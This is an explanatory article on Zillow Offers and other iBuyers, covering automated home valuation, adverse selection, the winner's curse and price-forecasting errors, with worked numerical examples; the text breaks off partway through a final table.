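# Algorithmic home buying and its failures: what Zillow Offers and its rivals show about letting AI systems make large purchases

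## How companies came to buy homes by algorithm

On November 2, 2021, Zillow, which runs the most visited real estate website in the United States, announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its business of buying houses for cash and reselling them, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reported a writedown of about $304 million on the houses (Zillow, 2021). A writedown is the loss a company records when it expects to sell goods for less than they cost.

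Zillow Offers was an iBuyer ("instant buyer"), a company that uses a pricing model to make fast cash offers for homes, then repairs and resells them. Opendoor started the business in 2014, followed by Offerpad in 2015 and the brokerage Redfin's RedfinNow in 2017. Zillow opened Zillow Offers in April 2018 in two test markets, Phoenix and Las Vegas. The dates for the later entrants come from the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed in a lawsuit in which Zillow shareholders accuse the company of misleading them. No court has tried those accusations, but the complaint also usefully describes how the business ran.

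Before Zillow began buying houses, it earned most of its money by selling ads and customer leads to real estate agents. Since 2006 it had also published the Zestimate, a free automated estimate of a home's current value. Buying houses was a much bigger step for Zillow than for Opendoor, which had never done anything else.

The iBuyers remained small nationally but gained a larger share of sales in a few markets. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, used property deeds to trace iBuyer purchases in five markets. In Phoenix, the iBuyers' share of home sales rose from less than 1 percent in 2015 to about 6 percent in 2018. They mostly bought fairly new houses on modest lots, priced between $100,000 and $250,000. Nationwide, their share of recent purchases was still only about 1 percent in late 2021, according to Vanek Smith and Ma's NPR radio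 report, *iBuyers use data to buy houses and turn a profit*.

### What the seller gets, and pays

In an ordinary sale, the owner hires an agent, lists the house, shows it to potential buyers and waits. In the data that Buchak and colleagues used, listed houses that sold took 91 days on average. Just under half of listed houses sold within three months, and only about 70 percent sold within a year. Few households can afford to own two homes at once, so a slow sale delays the next purchase, and sometimes a new job in another city.

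An iBuyer buys a home at once, holds it, and finds the next owner later, as a used-car dealer does with cars. The seller gets a firm cash price, skips the showings, and picks a moving date, which at Zillow could be anywhere from seven to 90 days out.

Sellers paid for this through a lower price and a higher fee. They accepted about 3.6 percent less than similar houses sold for in the same zip code and quarter, or roughly $9,000 on average. They also paid a service fee of 6.5 to 7.5 percent, while agents usually charge 6 percent or less. It is less clear whether sellers knew this. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleges in *In the Matter of Opendoor Labs Inc* that Opendoor told sellers they would make more by selling to it. One calculator on Opendoor's website showed the owner of a $200,000 house keeping $186,400 by selling to Opendoor and $182,000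 by selling traditionally. The calculator used the same sale price for both, but the 3.6 percent discount, which the economists measured across all the iBuyers, suggests that the prices differed.

### One purchase, step by step

The shareholders' complaint describes how Zillow traditionally priced a house. An owner looked up the Zestimate and, if they liked the number, asked Zillow for an offer. Zillow's pricing staff then adjusted the automated figure, and other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow used all this to work out the price at which it expected to resell the house, and sent the owner that figure as a first offer.

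If the owner wanted to proceed, Zillow sent a renovation team to inspect the house and list the repairs it needed before going on the market. Zillow subtracted the cost of those repairs from its first offer to get its final offer. An owner who accepted chose a closing date and got paid. Contractors then did the repairs, and Zillow put the house up for sale.

According to this description, the inspectors were the first people in the process to enter the house, and their job was to price repairs. The procedure had no obvious way to adjust the valuation for problems that didn't call for a repair, such as a dark living room or a loud road.

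Opendoor worked similarly. Owners entered details of their home in an online form, and Opendoor excluded some types of homes, such as those built before 1960. An automated system then estimated a value, which employees often adjusted by hand.

Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers resold houses conventionally, through the same listing services as everyone else, and had no special channel for finding buyers. The iBuyers listed houses for about 2.3 percent more than ordinary owners asked for comparable ones, then cut the price more aggressively if they didn't sell. About half of the houses sold within three months of purchase and three quarters within six. On average, the iBuyers resold for about 5 percent more than they had paid, before fees and costs.

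### How software puts a value on a house

An automated valuation model is software that estimates a home's market value from past sales and the home's features. The simplest kind is a hedonic regression, which treats the price of a house as a sum of prices for its parts. With invented numbers, a model for one city might look like this:

price = $120,000 + $120 × (square feet) + $15,000 × (bathrooms) − $1,000 × (age in years) + $50,000 (if the house is in a certain zip code) + error

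A 16-year-old house in that zip code with 1,800 square feet and two bathrooms has a predicted price of $120,000 + $216,000 + $30,000 − $16,000 + $50,000, or $400,000. Software calculates the coefficients from thousands of past sales by finding the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual prices. The error term accounts for everything about the house that affected its price but was not in the data.

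Buchak and colleagues ran a regression of this type on actual sales, using each house's recorded features, its zip code and the quarter of sale. It explained over 80 percent of the price variation in sales involving an iBuyer and 68 percent in other sales. They read the gap as a sign that ordinary buyers respond to things the formula lacks, such as the view, the state of the park next door or a neighbor's neglected house. Part of the gap may also come from iBuyers' preference for standard houses, which any formula would fit better.

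The Zestimate is a much more elaborate model with the same purpose. Zillow explained in *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm* in 2019 that it had trained neural networks (software that learns patterns from examples) on millions of photographs, so that a granite countertop in a kitchen photo would raise the estimate slightly. For houses already listed, the 2019 version also used the asking price and the number of days on the market.

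The asking price matters a good deal for an iBuyer. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, the Zestimate's median error was 2.65 percent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 percent for homes off the market. Much of the difference is probably because an asking price reflects the judgment of an owner and an agent who have both seen the inside of the house. The typical owner who wants an instant offer has not listed the house, so the model has no asking price to use.

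Three numbers in algorithmic home buying are easy to confuse. The current value is what the house would sell for today, which is what a Zestimate estimates. The future resale price is what the house will sell for some months from now, after the company has bought and repaired it. The offer is what the company chooses to pay, and it can be above or below the estimates of the other two. The FTC alleges, for example, that from about June 2019 Opendoor automatically set some offers below its own assessment of market value to cover the risk of resale.

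Suppose a house is worth $400,000 today, and the company expects prices to rise by 1 percent a month over the three months it needs to resell. It offers its forecast resale price, about $412,000. If prices then stay flat, the company has overpaid by $12,000 even though its estimate of the current value was exactly right. When Zillow closed the business, its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. An accurate Zestimate would not have solved that problem, because it estimates a home's current value rather than its future resale price.

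### The economics of one $400,000 home

Zillow planned to make money from its fee and from selling mortgages and closing services, rather than from buying homes cheaply. "We're not targeting making money on the transaction itself," Barton said in February 2021, according to the complaint. Zillow's finance chief, Allen Parker, spoke of a guardrail of plus or minus 200 basis points, or 2 percent, while the business grew. On a $400,000 house, that allowed a gain or loss of up to $8,000.

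Here is a rough account for such a house in a flat market, with a current value and expected resale price of $400,000 each and an invented repair bill. The discount of 3.6 percent, the fee of 7 percent and the holding period of 100 days are typical of what Buchak and colleagues found. The selling costs, mainly agents' commissions, are based on Zillow's shareholder letter of February 2021, which lists $71.3 million for the 5,337 homes the company sold in 2020, or about 4.2 percent of revenue. The holding cost is $225 a day, which one Zillow employee told Business Insider was the figure the company gave its workers for capital, taxes, insurance and other fees, according to Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021).

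| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Resale price, as forecast | $400,000 |
| Price offered to the owner | −$385,600 |
| Service fee from the owner | +$27,000 |
| Repairs: $10,000 withheld from the owner, $10,000 paid to contractors | $0 |
| Selling costs | −$16,700 |
| Holding cost, 100 days at $225 | −$22,500 |
| Left over | $2,200 |

If the house sells for 1 percent less than forecast, the $2,200 margin becomes a loss of about $1,800. At 3 percent less, the loss is nearly $10,000. Holding the house for ten extra days costs $2,250, which also eliminates the margin, as does a repair bill a few thousand dollars over the inspector's estimate.

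The $2,200 is only a rough estimate, because the inputs come from different companies and years. Part of the 3.6 percent discount may also reflect poor condition that the deeds data don't show, which would mean the table counts some repairs twice. But Zillow's actual accounts for 2020 give a similar result. The average house sold for about $320,500 and made a gross profit of $18,403 after purchase and renovation costs. Zillow spent about $13,400 on selling it, $3,600 on holding it, and $4,100 on interest. After some smaller accounting adjustments, Zillow lost $1,375 per house.

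Those holding and interest costs come to $7,700, far below the $22,500 in the table. One reason is that Zillow's figure excludes costs during renovation, which the company counted as part of the cost of the house. The employee's daily figure may also be too high for 2020. Zillow's gross profit was also lower, at under 6 percent of the sale price compared with about 10 percent in the table. The two differences roughly offset, and both calculations end within 1 percent of zero.

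The companies also had to pay for overheads. Mike DelPrete's *The Economics of iBuying* (2020) calculated that salaries, marketing, technology and rent added nearly $20,000 to Opendoor's costs for each home it sold. Zillow's home-buying segment lost $320 million before tax in 2020, although its loss on the houses themselves was small. The companies hoped to spread these overheads over more sales, which gave them a strong reason to buy more houses.

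A valuation error of 7.26 percent, about $29,000 on a $400,000 house, can exceed these margins. Analysts and inspectors should narrow the error, and a company that buys thousands of houses can tolerate large individual errors if overestimates and underestimates balance out. Adverse selection upsets that balance because owners who know of hidden faults accept offers more often than owners of better homes, so the company buys too many of the houses it overvalued. Distribution shift, a change in the world that makes a model's training data a poor guide to new cases, also upsets it. If house prices turn suddenly, the errors can all be in the same direction. On 1,000 houses like the one in the table, a shared overestimate of 3 percent would lose the company about $10 million, while errors of the same size spread evenly above and below would leave it with a small profit.

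## Adverse selection: which owners accept an instant offer

An owner who asks for an instant offer has often lived in the house for years, while the company sets its price using an online form, public records and perhaps some photographs. The owner then decides whether to sell at that price.

The economist George Akerlof worked out the consequences of adverse selection in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using used cars as his example. Buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon"), so they will only pay what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low. The cars still for sale are then worse on average, so buyers pay even less, and more owners of better cars keep theirs. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though many people would buy a good car at a fair price.

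The winner's curse is a related problem that arises even when the owner has no special knowledge. The term comes from bidding for oil drilling rights, which tended to go to the company that had most overestimated the oil. Suppose two iBuyers each value a $400,000 house, and each is equally likely to be $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low. The owner takes the higher offer. Both offers are too low a quarter of the time, and otherwise the winning offer is $20,000 too high. The winner therefore overpays by $10,000 on average, even though each company's offers are right on average. A single iBuyer has the same problem if the owner can compare its offer with an agent's opinion or with bids from ordinary buyers.

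### A hundred homes at the same price

Imagine a model that values 100 homes at $400,000 each. Half are really worth $380,000 and half $420,000, so the model's average error is zero. The owners know which kind they have. The company offers everyone $400,000, and they respond like this:

| | Homes worth $380,000 | Homes worth $420,000 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner accepts | 40 | 10 | $388,000 |
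| Owner declines | 10 | 40 | $412,000 |

A few owners of better homes accept because they need to move quickly, and a few owners of worse homes decline because they were only curious. The company has still overpaid by an average of $12,000 a home, or 3 percent, for a total of $600,000. Buying another thousand homes this way would multiply the total loss because the pricing errors would not cancel out.

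The company can still overpay after lowering its offer. Suppose it cuts the offer to $388,000, and 30 owners of worse homes and five owners of better ones accept. Those 35 homes are worth about $385,700 on average, so the company still overpays by $2,300 per home, and it buys almost a third fewer homes. This is Akerlof's spiral, but it need not drive out every owner of a good home, because some will accept less money for a fast sale.

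What the company needs to know is how much the homes it will actually get are worth:

expected profit per offer = (chance the owner accepts) × (average value of homes whose owners accept − offer − costs)

An ordinary valuation model instead estimates the average value of all homes with the same recorded features. The two values are equal only if the owner's decision doesn't depend on the home's hidden quality. A more accurate model helps because it reduces what owners know that the company doesn't. A discount also helps, and the iBuyers' average discount of 3.6 percent would roughly cover the overpayment in the table if the same 50 owners still accepted. Zillow had less of this protection in principle, because it began with an offer equal to its expected resale price and planned to make money from fees.

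### The accuracy check that Zillow cited

In early 2021, Zillow's executives cited a comparison that seemed to show their offers were accurate. On February 25, the company began using the Zestimate itself as an initial cash offer in some markets. The same day, its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, told Bloomberg television that when owners turned Zillow down and sold the traditional way, their homes were selling for within 1 percent of Zillow's offers, so "we're very accurate." Two weeks later the chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, made the same comparison and said, "It's a basis point off." On a $400,000 home, a basis point is $40. Both remarks appear in the shareholders' complaint.

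But this check covers only the homes Zillow didn't buy. In the example above, the declined homes sell for $412,000 on average. A manager who trusted the check would conclude that the $400,000 offers were 3 percent too low and raise them, even though the company is overpaying by 3 percent for the homes it gets.

Suppose the manager raises the offers to $412,000 and the same owners accept. The declined homes now sell for exactly what the company offered, so the error shown by the check falls from 3 percent to zero. But the homes the company bought are still worth $388,000, so it overpays by $24,000 on each, twice as much as before.

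A higher offer would actually tempt more owners to accept. If 45 owners of worse homes and 20 owners of better ones accepted $412,000, the declined homes would be worth about $414,300 on average, within 1 percent of the offer. The purchased homes would be worth about $392,300 on average, so the company would overpay by about $19,700 per home. The example's result therefore doesn't depend much on holding the split fixed.

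These numbers are invented, and the executives' remarks don't show how large the gap was at Zillow. Their figures could be correct whether selection was severe or negligible. Their check also has smaller weaknesses. It leaves out owners who declined an offer, held out for more and never sold. There could be many of them, since only about 60 percent of ordinary owners' listings in the data of Buchak and colleagues led to a sale. An average difference near zero can also hide large errors in both directions. And it is unclear from either quotation whether Zillow was comparing sale prices with its first offers or with its final ones, after subtracting repair costs.

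A better check would have compared the sale price of each home, both those Zillow bought and those whose owners declined, with the price Zillow had forecast when it made the offer, after allowing for repairs and any change in local prices since then. The difference between the two groups measures selection, and in the example it is $24,000 whether the company offers $400,000 or $412,000.

Allowing for changes in local prices matters a great deal in a rising market. If prices rise 1 percentage point a month faster than the company expected, holding a home for three months will offset a 3 percent overpayment, and the purchase will look good. Zillow knew what it had paid and received for every home it resold, but a simple average of those results reflects both how well it bought and how the market moved.

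Timing is a harder problem because some homes take more than six months to resell, and the ones that sell first are probably the better ones. The early results of a company that buys more homes every month will therefore look better than its purchases as a whole. Randomly varying offers by a percent or two across similar homes would partly solve this. The company would soon learn how many more owners accept a higher offer, and after the resales it would learn whether the extra homes were worth the money.

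### Which homes the iBuyers chose

Buchak and colleagues provide the best evidence on how real iBuyers coped with adverse selection. They studied about 6,000 iBuyer purchases between 2013 and 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, a suburb of Atlanta, and compared them with almost 900,000 other sales.

Most of the iBuyers' 5 percent spread came from buying at a 3.6 percent discount, but they also resold for 1.6 percent more than other sellers received for comparable homes. They earned 6.6 percentage points more a year than ordinary owners of similar houses, and only about 1.5 points of that came from rising prices. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the four economists, puts the discount at 3 percent in a more recent article for Columbia Business School.

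The iBuyers seem to have mostly kept adverse selection under control in those years. If they had been buying houses with hidden problems, such as noise or a bad smell, the next buyers would have noticed when they visited and paid less than for comparable homes. Instead, they paid more. Repairs could explain some of that premium, but only about 2 percent of iBuyers' listings mentioned renovations, compared with 10 percent of ordinary owners' listings.

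The iBuyers did this largely by being selective about which houses they bought. To show this, the economists fitted a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before the iBuyers existed, and found that it was least accurate for older houses and houses on large lots. They used listings from 2008 to 2012 to estimate which houses would sell within 90 days. Then they looked at which houses the iBuyers bought.

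In cities where they were active, the iBuyers bought none of the quarter of houses that were hardest to price, and they avoided houses with less than a 20 percent chance of selling within three months. In 2018, when they were buying about 5 percent of homes in these markets, a house with a predicted pricing error 10 percentage points higher was about 0.8 points less likely to be sold to an iBuyer, and one with a 10-point higher chance of a quick sale was about 0.4 points more likely. Another of the economists, Gregor Matvos, told Vanek Smith and Ma that the iBuyers went for houses "you can price pretty darn well using a computer algorithm."

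iBuyers' avoidance of hard-to-price houses is indirect evidence of adverse selection, since a company might avoid them because it dislikes large errors. Their returns are stronger evidence, because they earned least on the harder-to-price homes they bought. Adverse selection lowers the average return, while random errors would only have made returns more variable.

Owners of unusual houses that take a year to sell have the most to gain from an instant buyer, but the iBuyers didn't want those houses. Their offers went to people who could have sold fairly quickly anyway.

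### Why better pricing adds so little

Buchak and colleagues built a search model to find out what was limiting the iBuyers. The model simulates a market where buyers and sellers take time to find each other. Households live in a house until something changes, such as a new job, and then want to move. Half of them are impatient. They can own only one house at a time, so they must sell before they buy.

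A seller can list the house and wait, or sell to an iBuyer in 15 days. About 11 percent of houses have a hidden cost that the owner knows about, such as bad insulation, a noisy street or poor afternoon light. An ordinary buyer finds it by inspecting the house carefully, and the owner has to bear the cost. The iBuyer gets only an imperfect signal of whether the house is good or bad. It sets its offer to maximize expected profit, knowing that owners of houses with hidden costs are more likely to accept. After buying the house, the iBuyer has to keep it empty until it resells it, and a leaking roof may go unnoticed for weeks.

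The economists chose the model's settings to match the market in 2018, including the iBuyers' share of just under 5 percent. In the model, about 10 percent of impatient sellers use an iBuyer, and almost no patient ones do. The economists then changed one or two features of the model at a time and recalculated the iBuyers' share of sales.

| Change to the model | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
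| None (2018 market) | 4.9% |
| iBuyer takes 90 days to close | About 0% |
| iBuyer takes 25 days to close, with the same accuracy | Under 1% |
| iBuyer closes in 15 days, but with much worse valuations | Under 2% |
| iBuyer can't tell good houses from bad ones | Just over 1% |
| iBuyer rents out its houses while selling them, and avoids surprise upkeep costs | About 14% |
| Ordinary listings sell in about 30 days | Close to 0% |

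An iBuyer therefore has to be both fast and accurate. This is difficult because the natural way to learn more about a house is to spend longer looking at it, and taking ten extra days is enough to lose most customers.

Better pricing technology adds little because the iBuyers in the model are already good at pricing the homes they choose. The economists estimate that a typical hidden cost was about $1,500 and that the iBuyers mistook a house with such a cost for a sound one only 0.3 percent of the time. The time it takes to resell a house and the cost of keeping it empty limit the business. The economists estimate that even with perfect technology, iBuyers could reach at most about 20 percent of sales. They think that finding the next buyer faster would help iBuyers more than a better algorithm would.

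I would not stretch this result to every house, and neither do the economists.

They note that valuation errors could be much larger in the parts of the market that iBuyers avoid. A hidden cost of $1,500 is also far smaller than the $20,000 differences in the example of 100 homes, so the model fits careful iBuyers in 2018 better than it fits a company pushing to buy more homes.

A loss of pricing accuracy affects iBuyers far more than a gain. The study is forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Piskorski's article for Columbia Business School reports that a valuation error just above 5 percent of a home's value can make the iBuyers' market share collapse. The Zestimate's median error for unlisted homes was 7.26 percent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because analysts and inspectors correct some of the Zestimate's errors before a purchase, but they suggest that the business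 depended heavily on those corrections.

The last row of the table, in which ordinary listings sell within a month, is relevant to 2021. When homes sell that quickly, an owner with a good house has little reason to accept a discount for speed. In the simulation, about 80 percent of the purchases that had looked sound to the iBuyer had hidden costs. Zillow's data for June 2021 show that the median time to find a buyer was under 30 days in 67 percent of US metropolitan areas, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The economists conclude that iBuyers should have been shrinking then, but Zillow was growing.

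Amit Seru and his co-authors described the conflict between speed and accuracy in December 2020, and Seru was not surprised when Zillow Offers failed, according to Stanford GSB. But their discussion of Zillow's exit dates from July 2022, eight months afterward, and doesn't establish how much of the loss came from adverse selection.

### What owners report and what inspectors find

Because an iBuyer has so little time, it relies on what owners tell it. *iBuyer vs Agent*, by Zhang, Lu and Gui, models this as a signaling game, in which one side knows something and sends a message, and the other side decides how to respond. Here the owner reports on the home's condition and the iBuyer makes a cash offer. An owner with a damp basement can fill in the form much as an owner with a dry one would, and if the iBuyer can't tell the forms apart, it has to make both owners the same offer.

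Zhang and colleagues find that an iBuyer can still earn more than it would as an ordinary agent, provided it has enough market power to resell the homes at competitive prices. Without that power, adverse selection may keep it from breaking even.

Zillow inspected homes before making a final offer, which should help because an inspection can catch a failing roof or an old boiler. Suppose that in the example of 100 homes, inspectors find the fault in half of the worse homes, and the company cuts those 25 offers to $380,000. If the other owners accept $400,000 at the same rates as before, the company buys 20 of the remaining worse homes and 10 of the better ones at that price. These 30 homes are worth about $393,300 on average, so the average overpayment at $400,000 falls from $12,000 to about $6,700.

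An inspection is a big improvement, but an inspector who visits on a weekday morning won't hear the neighbor's parties or see how dark the living room gets by four o'clock. Zillow also subtracted repair costs from its first offer, but the complaint describes no step at which inspectors could raise an offer because a house was nicer than the model had assumed. Owners of those nicer homes would have kept declining. A more thorough inspection might fix some of this, but it would take time, and iBuyers attract sellers by offering a fast sale.

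Used-car dealers handle adverse selection better than algorithmic home buyers do, even though Akerlof built his theory on used cars. *Intermediaries in Decentralized Markets* (Li, Murry and colleagues, 2025) found that dealers get higher prices partly because they choose better cars to buy. A dealer can inspect and test-drive a car while the owner waits. Buchak and colleagues add, in the latest version of their study, that cars are more alike and easier to price than houses, and can be moved to where the buyers are.

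Zhang and colleagues propose another approach, in which the iBuyer adjusts its instant cash offer and later makes the owner a second payment that depends on the resale price. In an invented example, the company might pay $360,000 at closing and later add half of whatever the resale brings above $320,000. The owner of a $380,000 home would get $390,000 in total, and the owner of a $420,000 home would get $410,000. If the same 50 owners accepted as in the first example, the average overpayment would drop from $12,000 to $6,000. It would probably drop further, because the deal is now better for owners of good homes and worse for the others.

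Zhang and colleagues applied their analysis to major US housing markets where iBuyers operate and found substantial potential for higher profits. A more common remedy is to offer a menu of contracts and let people sort themselves, as insurers do with high and low deductibles. But they find that such menus can be expensive because of adverse selection, and may reduce the profits of an iBuyer with little market power.

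A payment tied to the resale also has drawbacks for the owner. Part of the money arrives months later, and the amount depends on how well someone else sells the house. An owner who needs the full price now to buy the next home may prefer a lower all-cash offer, and most of the iBuyers' customers are impatient owners like this.

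## 2018 to spring 2021: Zillow enters and prices outrun its model

### From two test markets to a $20 billion goal

Zillow began testing home buying in Las Vegas and Orlando in May 2017, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021), and launched Zillow Offers in April 2018. By the end of that year it had bought 686 homes and resold 177. Its parent company, Zillow Group (2019), reported that the home-buying segment took in $52 million in 2018 and lost $62 million before tax.

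The same day, Zillow Group (2019) announced that Rich Barton, a co-founder who had run the company until 2010, was returning as chief executive. The company also published new targets of buying 5,000 homes a month and taking in about $20 billion a year from home sales within three to five years. Zillow's total revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion.

Zillow's older business was slowing, with annual revenue growth falling from 31 percent in 2016 to 24 percent in 2018, according to the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint*. Zillow estimated the US market for real estate advertising at $19 billion a year and the value of homes sold at $1.9 trillion. Barton also thought the largest home buyer would have the lowest costs and might take most of the market. "We are in a race and we're racing to scale," he said that February.

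By the end of 2019 Zillow was buying homes in 22 markets. Its total revenue had more than doubled in a year, which Zillow Group (2020) credited mainly to home sales. Zillow stopped buying in early 2020, when the pandemic arrived. It announced in May that it would start again, and by August it was active in all 24 of its markets. Despite the interruption, its share of the iBuyer market grew from about 15 percent in 2019 to about 25 percent at the end of 2020, according to the complaint.

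### The 2 percent guardrail

Zillow judged each quarter's resales by their average return before interest. This was the sale price minus the costs of buying, repairing, holding and selling the home, as a percentage of the sale price. While the business grew, Zillow wanted this return to stay within two percentage points of breakeven. In a November 2021 letter to shareholders that WRAL TechWire quoted, the company said it had set out to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker." A market maker earns a fee for acting as an intermediary between buyers and sellers, and tries not to depend on price changes.

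The upper limit is unusual, and Barton explained it in May 2021 on Zillow Group's *Z Q1 2021 Earnings Call* (2021). He said home buying could only become "a giant business when the pricing is perceived to be fair," and that a high profit on resale suggested Zillow had underpaid the owner. The company's long-term target was higher, at 400 to 500 basis points, but for the time being it preferred to put any savings into better offers to win more customers.

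The measure of return left out overheads, so the business could lose money even when its return was inside the guardrail. In the last quarter of 2020, Zillow's homes returned 668 basis points before interest, but the segment still lost nearly $67 million, or more than $72,000 per home sold, as DelPrete calculated in Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push*.

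The guardrail was also a poor warning system. Zillow could calculate the return only after it had resold a home, several months after setting the price, so homes still being renovated didn't count. As Zillow described it, the guardrail was a target for average results and did not cap how many homes the company could own at once.

### Zestimates become cash offers

In February 2021, Zillow turned the Zestimates of more than 500,000 homes in 20 markets into standing offers. It invited eligible owners to sell at the price already shown on its website. Owners did not have to request an offer, and pricing staff did not adjust it. Zillow still sent an inspector before paying.

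Zillow had some reason to be confident. The Zestimate's median error was more than 14 percent when Zillow launched it in 2006, and about 2 percent for homes on the market by 2021. Executives also cited a comparison of the offers owners had declined with the prices those homes later sold for, but this could not detect overpayment on the homes Zillow bought.

But an offer equal to the Zestimate doesn't account for price changes before the resale. It is lower than Zillow could afford to pay when prices are climbing quickly, and too high when they are falling.

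The publicity brought in a record number of requests. Converting them into purchases proved harder.

### Too much profit and too few homes

In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow sold 1,965 homes and bought 1,856, so its inventory shrank. Barton's long-term goal would have required buying 15,000 homes in a quarter. Zillow Group (2021) told shareholders that its return before interest averaged $19,590 per home, or 549 basis points. The upper guardrail would have allowed about $7,100 on a home at the average sale price of about $357,000.

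Zillow earned about $38 million before interest on those resales, but the segment lost $58 million before tax. With such large overheads to cover, missing the purchase plan was serious.

Allen Parker, the finance chief, told investors in May that purchases were "not quite at the pace we planned." He said Zillow was still refining its models to catch up with accelerating home prices. Barton added that prices had moved more in the previous six months than in any similar period in the company's 35 years of data, up or down. Median sale prices in late April were 20 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Redfin figures that GeekWire (2021) reported.

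Managers were apparently drawing the same conclusion in private. In their complaint, the shareholders' lawyers quote an unnamed former senior data scientist as saying that the company had decided it was "under-modeling" the growth in home prices. On this account, Zillow believed it was making too much on each home and winning too little of the market. These are allegations, but they fit what Parker said publicly.

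The diagnosis was reasonable, because a company that offers its forecast resale price and then sells for much more has probably forecast too low. Falling costs also explain some of the profit. Zillow said operational improvements had added 280 basis points to the return compared with a year earlier. Without them, the return would have been about 269 basis points, still above the guardrail.

However, Zillow had probably priced most of the homes it sold that quarter in 2020 or very early in 2021. The profit on them showed that prices had grown faster over the winter than the company expected, but not how fast they would grow over the summer, when Zillow would resell the homes it was about to buy.

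Zillow may also have bought too few homes because owners could sell quickly without it. In the simulation by Buchak and colleagues, iBuyers lose nearly all their customers when ordinary listings sell within a month. A better forecast would win more owners at no real cost if Zillow's offers were too low, but if owners didn't need an instant buyer, Zillow could win them only by paying more than their homes were worth.

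The record number of requests for offers doesn't settle the question, because owners can request an offer without intending to sell. A comparison across Zillow's 25 markets might have helped. If many owners in slow markets but few in fast ones accepted offers at the same percentage of their home's current value, that would suggest that quick ordinary sales, rather than low forecasts, were keeping owners away.

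### How a pricing model falls behind the market

In the hedonic formula from the first section, each square foot added $120 to the predicted price. Suppose buyers start paying $140 per square foot. The formula may still rank the houses in the right order, but it now undervalues all of them, especially the largest. This is called distribution shift, because the relation between the houses' features and their prices has changed, even though the houses are the same.

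New sales eventually correct the formula, but houses sell rarely. American homeowners keep their homes for more than 10 years on average, while investors on the New York Stock Exchange hold a share for just under six months, according to Fortune (2021). At that rate, a neighborhood of 300 similar houses has only two or three sales a month.

Each of those sales is a noisy measure of the market. If individual prices typically differ from the model's prediction by 7 percent, the average of two or three will differ by about 4 or 5 percent, which is too much error to detect a market change of 1 percent a month. Software can reduce the error by including sales from more neighborhoods or more months, but prices in distant neighborhoods may move differently, and older sales are out of date.

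The data also arrive late. A buyer and seller may agree on a price a month or more before the sale closes, and the public record appears after that. Zillow also had to predict future prices. On the November 2021 call held to explain the closure, Barton said the business had depended on forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead (Zillow Group, 2021).

Suppose a model values a house at $400,000, but its latest sales data are two months old. Prices have been rising by 1.5 percent a month, which compounds to about 20 percent a year, as in spring 2021. The company expects to resell in four months, so it has to project prices over six months. Ignoring compounding, it forecasts a rise of 9 percent and offers $436,000.

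But growth slowed to 0.5 percent a month just after the data ended. Over the six months prices rise by only 3 percent, and the house sells for $412,000. The company has overpaid by $24,000, before fees and costs, even though it valued the house perfectly at the date of its data. In general:

overpayment = value × (expected monthly growth − actual monthly growth) × (age of data in months + months until resale)

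Reselling a month late would add another $4,000 to the error. By the same formula, a company has to forecast monthly growth to within a third of a percentage point to keep a six-month projection inside the 2 percent guardrail.

The same mistake is profitable when the market speeds up instead:

| | Growth slows from 1.5% to 0.5% a month | Growth speeds up from 0.5% to 1.5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the date of the data | $400,000 | $400,000 |
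| Value when the company makes its offer | $404,000 | $412,000 |
| Offer, equal to the forecast resale price | $436,000 | $412,000 |
| Actual resale price | $412,000 | $436,000 |
| Gain or loss before fees and costs | −$24,000 | +$24,000 |

The gains and losses don't cancel out over the years, because owners respond to the offers. When growth slows, the company offers $32,000 more than the house is worth that day. Even after paying a 7 percent fee, the owner keeps more than the house's current value, so almost anyone who was thinking of selling should accept. When growth speeds up, the offer only matches the current value and the fee is higher than an agent's, so most owners will decline.

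If the company buys 100 homes in the rising phase and 300 in the slowing phase, it loses $4.8 million overall, even though its forecasting errors are the same size in both directions. This form of adverse selection requires only that owners know roughly what their neighbors' houses are selling for this week, not that the homes have hidden faults.

Zillow bought few homes in early 2021, which fits the rising phase of the pattern. Its purchases later that year are weaker evidence for the other half, because by then Zillow was also deliberately raising its offers.

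On June 15, 2021, Zillow released a new version of the Zestimate built on a neural network and said it would react more quickly to market trends. That could reduce the delay in the data. In the slowing market above, a model with fully current data would correctly value the house at $404,000. If it still projected growth of 1.5 percent a month, the company would offer $428,000 and overpay by $16,000 instead of $24,000. Most of the error would remain because it comes from forecasting prices four months ahead.

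Barton said that Zillow had tested its forecasting on historical data and in many simulations before committing to the business. But a simulation that replays 35 years of prices can't include a rise bigger than any in those years unless someone adds one. The return stayed above the guardrail through the second quarter of 2021, when it was 576 basis points, but Zillow then expected a return of −500 to −700 basis points for the fourth. That swing of about 1,200 basis points was three times the full width of the guardrail. Zillow described it in the letter quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* (2021). Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing data company Zonda, told Builder that COVID "broke our models."

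### Why buying more homes does not average the error away

Some pricing errors cancel out, such as overvaluing one house by missing its dark living room and undervaluing the next by missing its beautiful garden. When such errors are independent, the typical error in the average valuation falls with the square root of the number of homes.

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, according to Michigan Public (2021). If errors on individual homes were independent and typically 7 percent, the average across all of them would typically be off by about 0.07 percent (7 percent divided by the square root of 9,680), or less than $300 per home at $400,000 each.

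A common error is one that all the homes bought at one time share, such as a forecast of price growth that is too high. It doesn't shrink at all. Here is how the two kinds of error compare at different sizes of business, again at $400,000 a home:

| Homes bought | Average error from independent 7% errors | Typical total gain or loss | Average error from a common 3% overestimate | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
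| 100 | 0.70% | $280,000 | 3% | $1.2 million |
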